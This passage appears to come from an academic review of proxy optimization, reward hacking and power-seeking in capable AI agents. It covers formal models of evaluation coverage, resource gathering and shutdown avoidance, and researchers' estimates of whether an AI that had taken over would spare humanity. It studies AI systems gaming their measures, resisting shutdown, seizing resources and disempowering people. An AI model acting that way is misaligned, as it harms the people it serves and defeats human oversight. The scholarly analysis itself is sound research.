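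*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that greater capability increases the risk of optimizing a proxy past the point where doing so helps. Its example is an apocryphal nail factory, which met a quota for the number of nails with tiny useless ones and a quota for their weight with huge useless ones. In Wang and Huang's basic model, a larger budget alone can't make the real goal worse, because every dimension gets more effort. The real goal gets worse only if something else changes too, such as λ, the range of things the agent can do, or the evaluation.

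Developers can also lower λ for particular dimensions by correcting an agent's failures. Wang and Huang describe a practice in which developers record these failures in instruction files and later train the corrections into the model. Meanwhile, new tools create dimensions that no correction covers yet.

### When evaluation falls behind

The main limit Wang and Huang identify on the benefits of a larger budget is that the number of things to evaluate can grow faster than anyone's ability to evaluate them. An agent with more tools has more ways to combine them, and a share of those combinations raises new questions of quality. If every tool adds one dimension and every pair of tools adds another, an agent with 10 tools has 55 dimensions and an agent with 50 tools has 1,275. An evaluation team that can cover five dimensions per tool covers 91% of them for the agent with 10 tools and 20% for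 the agent with 50. More generally, by Proposition 2, the share of dimensions covered tends to zero when spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

The counting is sound if interactions multiply this way and each needs its own test. Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single evaluator could judge all of an agent's work, and they reply that one overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This reply fails because one score is enough if it responds to every dimension. The principal's total welfare is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would choose the first-best. In practice the score usually won't respond to every dimension, but that is because the evaluator doesn't know enough, not because it reports only one number.

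Wang and Huang then infer from falling coverage that distortion grows without bound. This requires distortion to increase whenever coverage falls, which they attribute to Proposition 1, but that proposition is only that unmeasured dimensions get too little. The distortion index of an unmeasured dimension is 1 − λ at any level of coverage, so it can't grow without bound.

Total value doesn't behave as they need it to either. Extend the square-root example to a large number of equally valuable dimensions, still with λ = 0.9:

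| Share of dimensions measured | Total value as a share of the first-best |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 9% | 57% |
| 1% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 96% |

The agent does worst when the evaluation covers about 9% of the dimensions. Below that, its performance improves, because the evaluation covers so few dimensions that the small weight the agent gives the others determines how it spends most of the budget. This improvement is probably unrealistic, since the model assumes that an agent works just as hard when almost none of its work is evaluated. But it shows that the step fails mathematically when λ is below 1. At λ = 1, lower coverage always makes the outcome worse, and an agent with 1% coverage achieves only 10% of the first-best.

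Wang and Huang's inequality implies that better coverage and a lower λ are substitutes, meaning that each makes the other less valuable, although they call the two complements. The example also supports this, since raising coverage from 50% to 75% increases total value from 77% to 89% of the first-best when λ = 0.9, but only from 95% to 97% when λ = 0.5. This is better for principals than complementarity would be, because a principal who can't measure much can partly make up for it by aligning the agent better.

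Wang and Huang predict that the same base model will do worse on unevaluated dimensions when it has more tools, but they leave testing this to future work. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses their idea to flag poorly covered dimensions, but its index leaves out λ. If no test covers honesty, the library assigns honesty the maximum distortion of 1, whatever weight the model gives it. The library also multiplies distortion by a factor that grows with the number of tools, which is a heuristic according to its documentation.

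The title of Wang and Huang's paper presents reward hacking in general as an equilibrium, but the propositions cover only underinvestment in unmeasured quality. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey, separates such underinvestment from exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests, and tampering with the environment a model runs in, and warns against pooling them. It still finds accounts based on limited evaluation useful for explaining why omitted dimensions stay neglected without any malice on the agent's part.

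Catalini and colleagues raise a similar worry about coverage with a different argument. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how cheap checking can get. Companies then find it profitable to deploy agents whose work nobody has verified. Measured output rises, and the agents use real resources on work that meets its metrics but fails people's intentions. They call this a "Hollow Economy". They also describe a better outcome, in which verification grows along with what agents can do. In their model, the result therefore depends on investment in checking, which societies can choose, as well as on capability.

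### A possible threshold

In both propositions the agent takes its evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that this holds only up to some level of capability. Below that threshold, the agent spends its whole budget on the work, and the principal's welfare rises with the budget. Above it, further work brings such small returns that the agent does better by making its output harder to assess, and the principal's welfare may fall over some range as the budget grows further.

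People have damaged the measure they were judged by, which is worse than neglecting what it leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

The conjecture has less support than the propositions. It assumes that evaluation never gets better as agents become more capable, because more complex work is harder to judge. More capable systems could help with the judging, though Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Wang and Huang also have to assume how quickly the payoff from degrading the evaluation grows with the budget, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified a condition the proof needs. They don't estimate where the threshold lies. Marklund and colleagues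 prove that a similar rise and fall occurs, but in a model where the harm doesn't depend on an agent weakening its evaluation.

The first half of the conjecture is that greater capability strictly improves the principal's welfare up to the threshold, which favours the relaxation view.

### Joint production and side effects

In the models so far, effort on the measured attribute affects the omitted one only by using up the budget. Wang and Huang concede in a section on correlated dimensions that unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on effort spent on measured ones. Effort on reasoning, for example, may improve both accuracy and coherence. They say this softens the distortion but doesn't remove it.

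That is correct for distance from the first-best, but joint production changes the absolute level of the omitted attribute a good deal more. Suppose that in the two-attribute example each unit of measured quality also produces 0.3 units of the omitted attribute. As with the recommender, the omitted attribute then rises with the budget even under a pure proxy, from 3 at a budget of 100 to 30 at a budget of 10,000. With λ = 0.9, it reaches 3.95 at a budget of 100, against 8.47 in the first-best. Only about 1 of that 3.95 comes from the agent's regard for the omitted attribute, and the rest comes from the spillover.

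The spillover can also be negative. If each unit of measured quality destroys 0.3 units of the omitted attribute, the agent with λ = 0.9 leaves that attribute about 2 below zero at a budget of 100 and about 20 below zero at a budget of 10,000. At the larger budget, the agent puts a hundred times as much effort into the omitted attribute, but returns diminish, so this yields only about 10 units instead of 1, while the damage rises from about 3 units to about 30. In this example, a larger budget lowers the omitted attribute whenever each unit of measured quality destroys more than about a tenth of a unit, which is roughly the weight the agent gives it. The earlier result that omitted attributes gain from a larger budget therefore holds for the effort they receive, but for their level only when side effects are small enough.

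*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) presents a principal-agent model of systems that combine several AI outputs. The model's basic setup includes links between dimensions of output, which the paper compares to the substitutes and complements in multitask models. Which kind of link dominates in a given case is an empirical question, and the answer may matter more than a modest difference in λ.

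### Giving omitted attributes more weight

If omitted attributes do badly because the agent gives them too little weight, a principal can look for an agent that gives them more. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) find that when some parts of performance are harder to measure than others, firms do best to hire managers biased toward the poorly measured parts. In the square-root example, an agent with λ = 0.9 would choose the first-best if its own regard for the omitted attribute were ten times the principal's. But to choose such an agent, the principal has to know which attributes the evaluation omits, and the most worrying omissions are the unknown ones.

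Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of weaker incentives seems to have very little downside in Wang and Huang's model because the model fixes the budget. At a budget of 100, cutting the reward rate r from 1 to 0.1 raises the omitted attribute from 0.995 to 4.66 and total value from 77% to 96% of the first-best. Outside the model, an employee on weaker incentives may do less work, and an AI system trained on a weaker signal may end up less capable.

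They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. If two agents each have half the budget and can work on only one attribute, the example reaches the first-best, even if both agents care very little about the omitted attribute. This again assumes that an agent with nothing to gain from the evaluation still works at full effort. The principal must also be able to separate the tasks, which isn't possible for honesty, for instance, because one system can't supply the honesty in what another system says.

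A principal can also give weight to an attribute by keeping the agent uncertain about what the evaluation covers. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models a developer who trains an AI system to score well on a benchmark. A fixed, published benchmark gives the developer no reason to improve anything outside it. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private set, the developer trains for every task that might be in the set, including some the evaluator has never thought of. In the square-root example, if the developer cares only about the score but thinks each attribute is equally likely to be tested, the developer divides the budget equally and reaches the first-best.

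The effect fades with repetition, because the developer learns more from each round of results about what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can restore the incentive by continually adding kinds of tasks that earlier tests missed. But the uncertainty gives no weight to an attribute that neither the evaluator nor the developer has thought of, however many times the evaluator draws tasks.

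## Models of resource gathering by capable agents

The models so far assume that a system cannot change its own budget. A capable system may be able to enlarge it, and then it matters where the extra resources come from. A recommender that fills an idle hour on a train gains an hour of attention and harms nobody, but if it fills an hour that the viewer would have slept, it gains the same hour and reduces the viewer's well-being.

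### Why resources help with almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable autonomous systems would pursue a few of the same subgoals, whatever their final goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain the argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) with a system that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. If somebody destroyed the system or changed its goal, the universe would contain fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to gather matter and energy, which it can use to make more paperclips.

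The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Certain means, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In a 2014 passage that Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations it would have a reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources", which include human beings.

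Bostrom moves here from the claim that certain means would be useful to agents to the claim that agents will pursue them. Gallow objects that he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, even though being one would help him pursue his ends, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes a stronger claim, that agents will pursue such means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

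The absorption view requires that capable agents gather resources in practice, and that they take them from places where this hurts the values the objective omits. It doesn't depend on the stronger claim, since a recommender can take time from its viewers' sleep while people remain in charge of the world.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions. At each time step, the agent splits its resources, which can include energy, matter and technology, among the regions and acts in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its action then determines the region's next state and the resources that come back. The agent has a separate utility for the final state of each region, and it picks the feasible strategy with the highest total utility.

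The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it values every state of the region equally. Suppose people live in such a region. A *cheap lunch* there is a course of action that returns everything the agent puts in and, at some point, more. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return more than that.

Theorem 1 shows that if the agent can take a cheap lunch using only resources that its best plan leaves unused, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The agent loses nothing by doing so, but it may have other optimal strategies that leave the region alone. Theorem 2 shows that every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if a cheap lunch there would let the agent achieve a better outcome in the other regions than it could without those resources.

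1. A strategy that extracts nothing from the people's region gets at most u from the other regions.
2. The people's region adds the same constant to the agent's utility whatever happens there.
3. The strategy that uses the cheap lunch gets more than u from the other regions, plus the same constant. So a strategy that extracts nothing can't be optimal.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the best and worst states of the region differ by Δ in the agent's utility, the agent still extracts resources whenever they add more than Δ to its utility elsewhere.

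The paper illustrates the theorems with a *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a row of bits set to 0, 1 or X. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose the people's region has ten bits, the agent is indifferent to that region, and the other regions contain at least ten 0s. Under every optimal strategy, the agent then burns at least nine of the people's ten bits.

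If the other regions had only three 0s and the rest were 1s, the agent would need just three units of energy. It would lose nothing by either sparing or burning the remaining seven bits, so their survival would be a matter of luck.

A little regard for the people's region may not help either. If the agent values a 1 there half as much as a 1 elsewhere, it will still burn the 1 in the region to make one elsewhere once it has used up the energy sources it values less. This is the constant-returns case again, in which an agent with some regard for an omitted attribute can still allocate nothing to it.

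### Gathering that harms nobody

Theorem 2 shows only that the agent's actions in a region produce new resources. The region may or may not be harmed, because the theorem doesn't specify its final state. In the Bit Universe, however, gathering always does damage because the agent can get energy only by destroying bits.

The absorption view depends on the premise that some of the resources the agent gathers sustain omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly assume in their proof that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources. An agent that draws only on matter and energy that nobody uses enlarges its budget without taking resources from the omitted attributes, though they don't gain any either.

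The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could take the plentiful energy elsewhere and still strip the region where people live. To show that the agent would spare that region, Tipler would have to show that stripping it would use more resources than it yields, which they find implausible for Earth, given its sunlight and biomass.

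### The marginal test

Looking at a single unit of a resource makes their reply more exact. Suppose taking a unit uses k of some resource and yields r of the same resource. The agent's budget goes from B to B + r − k. If the agent always prefers a larger budget, it takes the unit whenever r is greater than k, however large its budget already is. An agent that uses 1 joule to get 3 ends up 2 joules ahead, whether it started with 100 joules or 10 billion. Diminishing returns don't change this, because they reduce the value of the joule it uses as well as the value of the joules it gains.

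Having more energy can even make the agent more likely to take the unit. An agent with only 1 joule will use it on a source that returns 10 joules rather than one that returns 3, while an agent with plenty of joules can use both sources.

Diminishing returns can lead an agent to leave a unit of resources untaken when taking it has a downside not measured in resources, such as a risk or damage to something the agent values. Suppose the agent's utility from its budget is the square root of that budget. One more unit adds about 0.05 at a budget of 100 and about 0.000005 at a budget of 10 billion. If harm to the region the unit comes from would lower the agent's utility by 0.001, the agent takes the unit at the smaller budget and leaves it at the larger one. It switches at a budget of about 250,000.

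| | Budget 100 | Budget 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from one more unit | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| If the unit costs less than it yields, in the same resource | Takes it | Takes it |
| If taking the unit costs 0.001 of utility | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Largest risk of losing everything that the agent accepts for one unit | About 0.5% | About 1 in 20 billion |

In the relaxation view, the hope that a slight regard for people would be enough depends on this effect. It fails if the agent's utility rises in proportion to its budget, because one more unit is then worth 1 at every budget and a loss of 0.001 never deters the agent from taking it. It can also fail when the agent can take a lot at once. If a single act reduces utility by 0.001 but yields 1,000 units, the gain from those units at a budget of 10 billion is about 0.005, so the agent goes ahead.

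The risk of losing everything can deter an agent from taking one more unit even without diminishing returns, because a richer agent has more to lose. If utility equals the budget, an agent with a budget of 100 accepts a risk of about 1% to gain one more unit, but an agent with a budget of 10 billion accepts a risk of only about 1 in 10 billion. A risk of losing a fixed amount doesn't deter a rich agent in the same way, because it is roughly equivalent to using more of a resource the agent has plenty of.

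### Whether capability lowers the cost as well

If an agent gives no weight to people's values, only effort and risk deter it from taking the resources that sustain those values. A more capable agent can probably take them with less effort and risk.

Some earlier writers had argued that capable systems would behave well because trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than force or other means would. They consider it reasonable to expect trade with a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But if the machine could gain far more by rearranging the region where people live, and people could not prevent it, the machine would have no reason to keep trading.

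Growth then makes people's resources safer if the risk the agent will accept falls faster than the risk it faces in taking them. With square-root utility, an agent with a budget of 100 won't run a 1% risk of losing everything to take one more unit from people. At a budget of 10,000 it accepts a risk of at most about 0.005%, so the unit is safer than before if the actual risk is still 1%. But if the agent has also become able to cut the risk to 0.001%, it takes the unit.

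Gallow is sceptical of claims that the costs of acquiring resources fall with intelligence. He argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so any claim that costs are low for a superintelligence is a claim about its desires. This is persuasive for costs that arise because the agent cares about what it would damage, since getting better at mining does not make an agent care less about a forest. It is less persuasive for energy use and the risk of failure, because a more capable agent can, more or less by definition, achieve the same result with less of both.

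### How many goals call for gathering

Gallow also questions whether agents would gather resources at all. He assumes that a superintelligent agent's desires are chosen at random from all possible desires and asks which kinds of choice it is more likely to make than if it picked one of its options at random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but no bias towards acquiring resources. For example, if the agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only slow it down.

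This criticism weakens the claim that almost any goal leads an agent to gather resources. But the absorption view needs a claim about proxies, and people don't choose proxies at random. Gallow grants that training a system for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task than anything else. More attention is always useful to a recommender that maximizes watch time, even if it isn't useful for most possible goals. As the milk example shows, a proxy would avoid this problem if the agent could satisfy it completely and quickly.

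In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more favourable to Omohundro and Bostrom. He also considers an agent with random values and assumes that it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He measures the agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. One option can offer more power than another in four ways.

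| Range under option A, compared with option B | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| Contains everything in B's range, and more | Is more likely to choose A |
| Extends beyond B's range in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Contains a copy of B's range with the outcomes swapped around, and more | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| Extends beyond such a copy in every direction | Is more likely to choose A |

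All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power fit the second row if they make an agent better at achieving every possible outcome. An agent with random values would then almost certainly take them if they were free, and would accept at least a small risk to get them. So Tarsney's result supports the prediction of resource gathering itself. But he notes that this is a considerable idealization, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

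He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes prefers to rule out the bad one, because that guarantees success, while the second option gives it a five in six chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability to a half, because ruling out another would leave it at a third. We therefore can't say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing which sort of agent it is.

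This limit matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most expected-utility maximizers to find such power tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. He thinks convergence would help relatively little in predicting what an agent will do in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody could hope for such power.

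Tarsney leaves open when one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. Friends ordering a pizza could each have complete power over the toppings if all of them would accept anyone's suggestion. Once they want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly rivalrous. The absorption view depends on resources being at least partly rivalrous too, and results about how useful resources are cannot establish that.

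### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove theorems about a different kind of power. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two others and stay in either forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

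The proofs use reward functions made by shuffling the same rewards among states. Suppose an agent can go left to a few states or right to a larger set that contains a copy of the left-hand set. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of each left-hand state and its copy makes going right better. So at least half of the shuffles make going right at least as good as going left.

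Suppose an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can end up in any of 1,000 states and stay there, and one of those states is being switched off. If the rewards all differ and are shuffled among the states, shutdown is the best state in only one in 1,000 of the possible shuffles. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown.

These theorems are about keeping options open and don't establish that agents gather resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care almost as much about later rewards as immediate ones will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents. The shutdown result is more relevant to the remedies for a bad proxy, because a principal who corrects the proxy along the way must be able to switch the system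 off.

Thorstad challenges even the result about shutdown by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffles of the rewards favour going there. Then either designers can make agents harmless just by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would recognise that all of Dreamland's states are much the same. In the second case, counting states was never good evidence about what the agent would do.

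He also argues that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard.

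Both of Thorstad's objections succeed against the counting argument, and they undermine the conjecture about gathering to the extent that it rests on counting. They are less reassuring about a known proxy. A recommender that maximizes watch time would get none in Dreamland or while switched off, so it would have a reason to avoid both, and this argument doesn't depend on counting reward functions.

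### How far the gathering goes

Most of Thorstad's criticism is about extent. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts as plausible that an agent indifferent to people would strip their region of resources, and compares this to how he grinds coffee beans every morning without thinking about their welfare, but he doesn't consider the point new. This concession is important for the absorption view because an agent pursuing a pure proxy is indifferent to everything the proxy omits.

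His objections are stronger against Theorem 3, which concerns agents that care somewhat about people. The theorem shows that such agents will sometimes move resources away from people, as most decision-makers sometimes do and should. It doesn't show that they would take enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they value the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly. By the marginal test, valuing others modestly is enough to prevent such destruction if further power brings sufficiently small returns.

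Thorstad also objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to recognize or respond to the moral reasons against doing so. He notes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, and says that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would not be moved by them has to argue for it. The absorption view does assume that the agent would not be moved by moral judgements, but it can allow that the agent understands morality perfectly well.

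Another objection is that Benson-Tilsen and Soares ignore the designers, who could easily give the people's region a large weight, so that the agent would direct resources into it. This helps only if the agent and the people want the same things for the region. Suppose people in the Bit Universe want their row of bits to alternate between 0 and 1. An agent that gives their region an enormous weight but values only 1s will fill it with 1s, because it gives no weight to the alternating pattern.

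Thorstad also suggests that designers could cap the agent's utility, make it averse to risk, or have it estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic and rule out acts that score too low. Capping utility helps when taking more exposes the agent to a risk or a loss it cares about. But if the agent's utility still rises slightly with every unit of a resource, it keeps taking whatever yields more of that resource than it uses up. Ruling out catastrophic acts could prevent the worst single decisions, but a long series of small ones might pass, each taking a little more of what people need.

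Thorstad (2026) considers whether training would produce agents so badly misaligned that they would disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, since even an agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Catastrophe would require agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm. Whether the second condition holds depends partly on the agent's resources. If an agent considers disempowering people as bad as losing a million units of its proxy goal, and values every unit equally, that aversion protects people only until disempowering them would yield more than a million units.

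To argue against such extreme misalignment, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognize when an objective leaves something out, but weaker evidence about what a system would do when pursuing such an objective. Some AI agents have since gone well beyond their tasks.

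## Estimates of what sparing human values would cost a powerful system

Frank Tipler claimed that powerful agents will have too much to bother with humanity. In a popular later version of this argument, effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, often say that superintelligent systems will leave Earth alone because they will have a whole solar system to use. People need only a minute part of that, so a system would give up almost nothing by letting them keep it. Writers who have tried to estimate the loss mostly agree that it would be tiny, but they disagree about whether that protects anybody.

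### The price in sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the AI's energy by that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault can afford but won't give.

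Someone who can easily afford a thing still needs a reason to buy it. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. The AI likewise needs a reason to leave the particular gap that faces Earth.

Yudkowsky adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could run on 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This leaves out the energy people lose in growing food and use in heating homes, but even a thousand times as much would be less than half a percent of that sunlight. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore support them without the resources of a large solar system. Abundance looks almost irrelevant to whether people survive, because having more resources wouldn't lead an AI to support them if it didn't want them to live.

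This defeats the argument from abundance alone. It doesn't establish that the motive would be missing, which Yudkowsky argues for elsewhere.

### What the system would gain by killing people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would use the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, because it would take any resource that yields more energy than extracting it uses up. The extra energy could let it launch space probes sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. Soares also points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, and that killing them may be easier than guarding against this.

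Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing people. He said that sparing them would mainly delay the AI, by about a month at his guess, because it would have to expand its industry without making Earth uninhabitable.

By a rough calculation, a month's delay would shrink the volume of space that probes could reach by only about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. Probes travelling at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year, which reduces the reachable volume by roughly three parts in 16.5 billion.

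Christiano also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could guard against people using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and have less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from them. With so few resources at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well.

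Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no regard for people. He and Christiano can therefore both be right about the case each describes. But Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks it quite likely that an AI would care slightly. He still puts the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. For example, AIs at war with each other might seize whatever they could, or a fairly weak AI might kill people to win.

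### When a small motive is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, later tried to combine these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually reach, and that keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth. The table lists these estimates next to Yudkowsky's, which are fractions of a single star's output.

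| What the system leaves to people | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Energy for 8 billion human bodies | 2 parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output |
| The sunlight that now reaches Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output |
| Life as digital copies | A trillionth of all reachable resources |
| A preserved Earth | Under a billionth of all reachable resources |
| Half of the reachable universe | Half of all reachable resources |

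The last row describes a different kind of outcome, and no estimate of what a system would give up by letting humans survive supports it. Soares says he cares mainly about humanity's share of the wider universe, so he hasn't thought much about whether people might survive in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. That seems right, and is a reason to judge survival separately from humanity's share of the future.

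On survival, Greenblatt thinks AIs that have taken over are about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but that there is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that such a motive exists and works. He describes three main ways it could fail:

- The AI is impatient. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, a month's delay costs it about 0.8% of everything it values, which is eight million times a billionth.
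- Several AIs are racing each other and can't agree to stop. A month that means almost nothing to all of them together could cost any one of them most of its share.
- The AI never gets round to it. People and organizations rarely act on their very smallest priorities, even the cheap ones.

Greenblatt estimates that if an AI takeover happens, about half of people would die and extinction is about 25% likely. These figures include deaths during the takeover itself and account for the chance that an AI actively wants to harm people. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

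A commenter on the notes questioned whether an AI that cares slightly about something would spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Suppose that preserving Earth requires an AI to give up one galaxy out of a billion. If it values every galaxy equally and values Earth at half a galaxy, it takes the galaxy, regardless of the 999,999,999 others it has.

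More capability can make an AI like this less likely to spare Earth. As its reach grows, a month's delay loses it the same share of the galaxies it could reach, but a larger number of them, while the value it puts on Earth stays fixed.

Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks this is a natural way to care, because even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. That answers the objection for AIs that care in this way, but it makes his 85% a claim about the motive's form as well as its existence. As in the models with small positive weights, whether a slight regard secures any resources depends on how quickly returns to everything else diminish.

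### Whether training would leave such a motive

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024) collects an exchange about where a small motive to be kind to humans might come from. Christiano argues from humans, the only example we have of an intelligent species. He thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on respecting the preferences of weaker creatures, although evolution did not directly select for this. He sees no good reason to expect a million times less from AI systems, especially since developers train them on human writing and reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming kind.

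Humans may have become kind under unusual conditions. According to *Niceness is unnatural*, people can detect when someone wants to make deals without really caring, and those who don't care do less well as a result. The incentive to care would weaken for a system that no longer needed anyone's trust. But developers and users also prefer models that seem to care, so training may provide a similar incentive before a system reaches that point.

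Soares's main objection is that an AI could care about weaker beings in many ways, and most of those ways would not go well for us. It might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. It might also find something better to do with the same resources. Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures with more of what he values, such as an understanding of friendship.

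Christiano finds this an odd picture of kindness, because most people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they learned that the creatures saw the help as no better than murder. This seems persuasive about ordinary human kindness, but it assumes that an AI's kindness would include listening to the people it was helping. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view during the exchange, coming to think it more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them to suit its preferences.

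Oliver Habryka, who also took part, doubts that kindness would survive greater intelligence. He compares kindness to earlier people's concern for the gods in the sky and the spirits that made plants grow. Modern people stopped caring about the spirits because they no longer believed the spirits existed, not because they decided to be cruel. An AI that understood the world much better than we do might similarly stop seeing "the preferences of existing people" as a sensible thing to care about. Greenblatt finds this implausible for humans. He thinks that even after long reflection, they would mostly still want to preserve people who want to live.

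Greater capability could reduce what a system gives up by sparing people, but if Habryka's objection is right, it could also remove the system's reason for sparing them.

Christiano accepts one argument of this kind. Evolution had little time to remove human kindness after humans became intelligent, whereas developers keep training AI systems after they become intelligent. He agrees that kindness will eventually disappear if it is often a serious disadvantage in that training. A small motive to be kind is therefore safest where acting on it sacrifices almost no reward, and most at risk where the proxy and the omitted value compete strongly.

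Competition between AIs could have a similar effect, since those that devote no resources to people might out-compete the rest. Greenblatt replies that an AI with a small regard for people can avoid falling behind by not acting on that regard until its power is secure. This works as long as people can wait, but if an all-out race heated the oceans, people would need shelters before the race ended.

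### Whether people could buy their safety

Trade and compromise might protect people even if AIs placed no value on them. War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so in simple economic models, well-informed, rational parties usually prefer a settlement.

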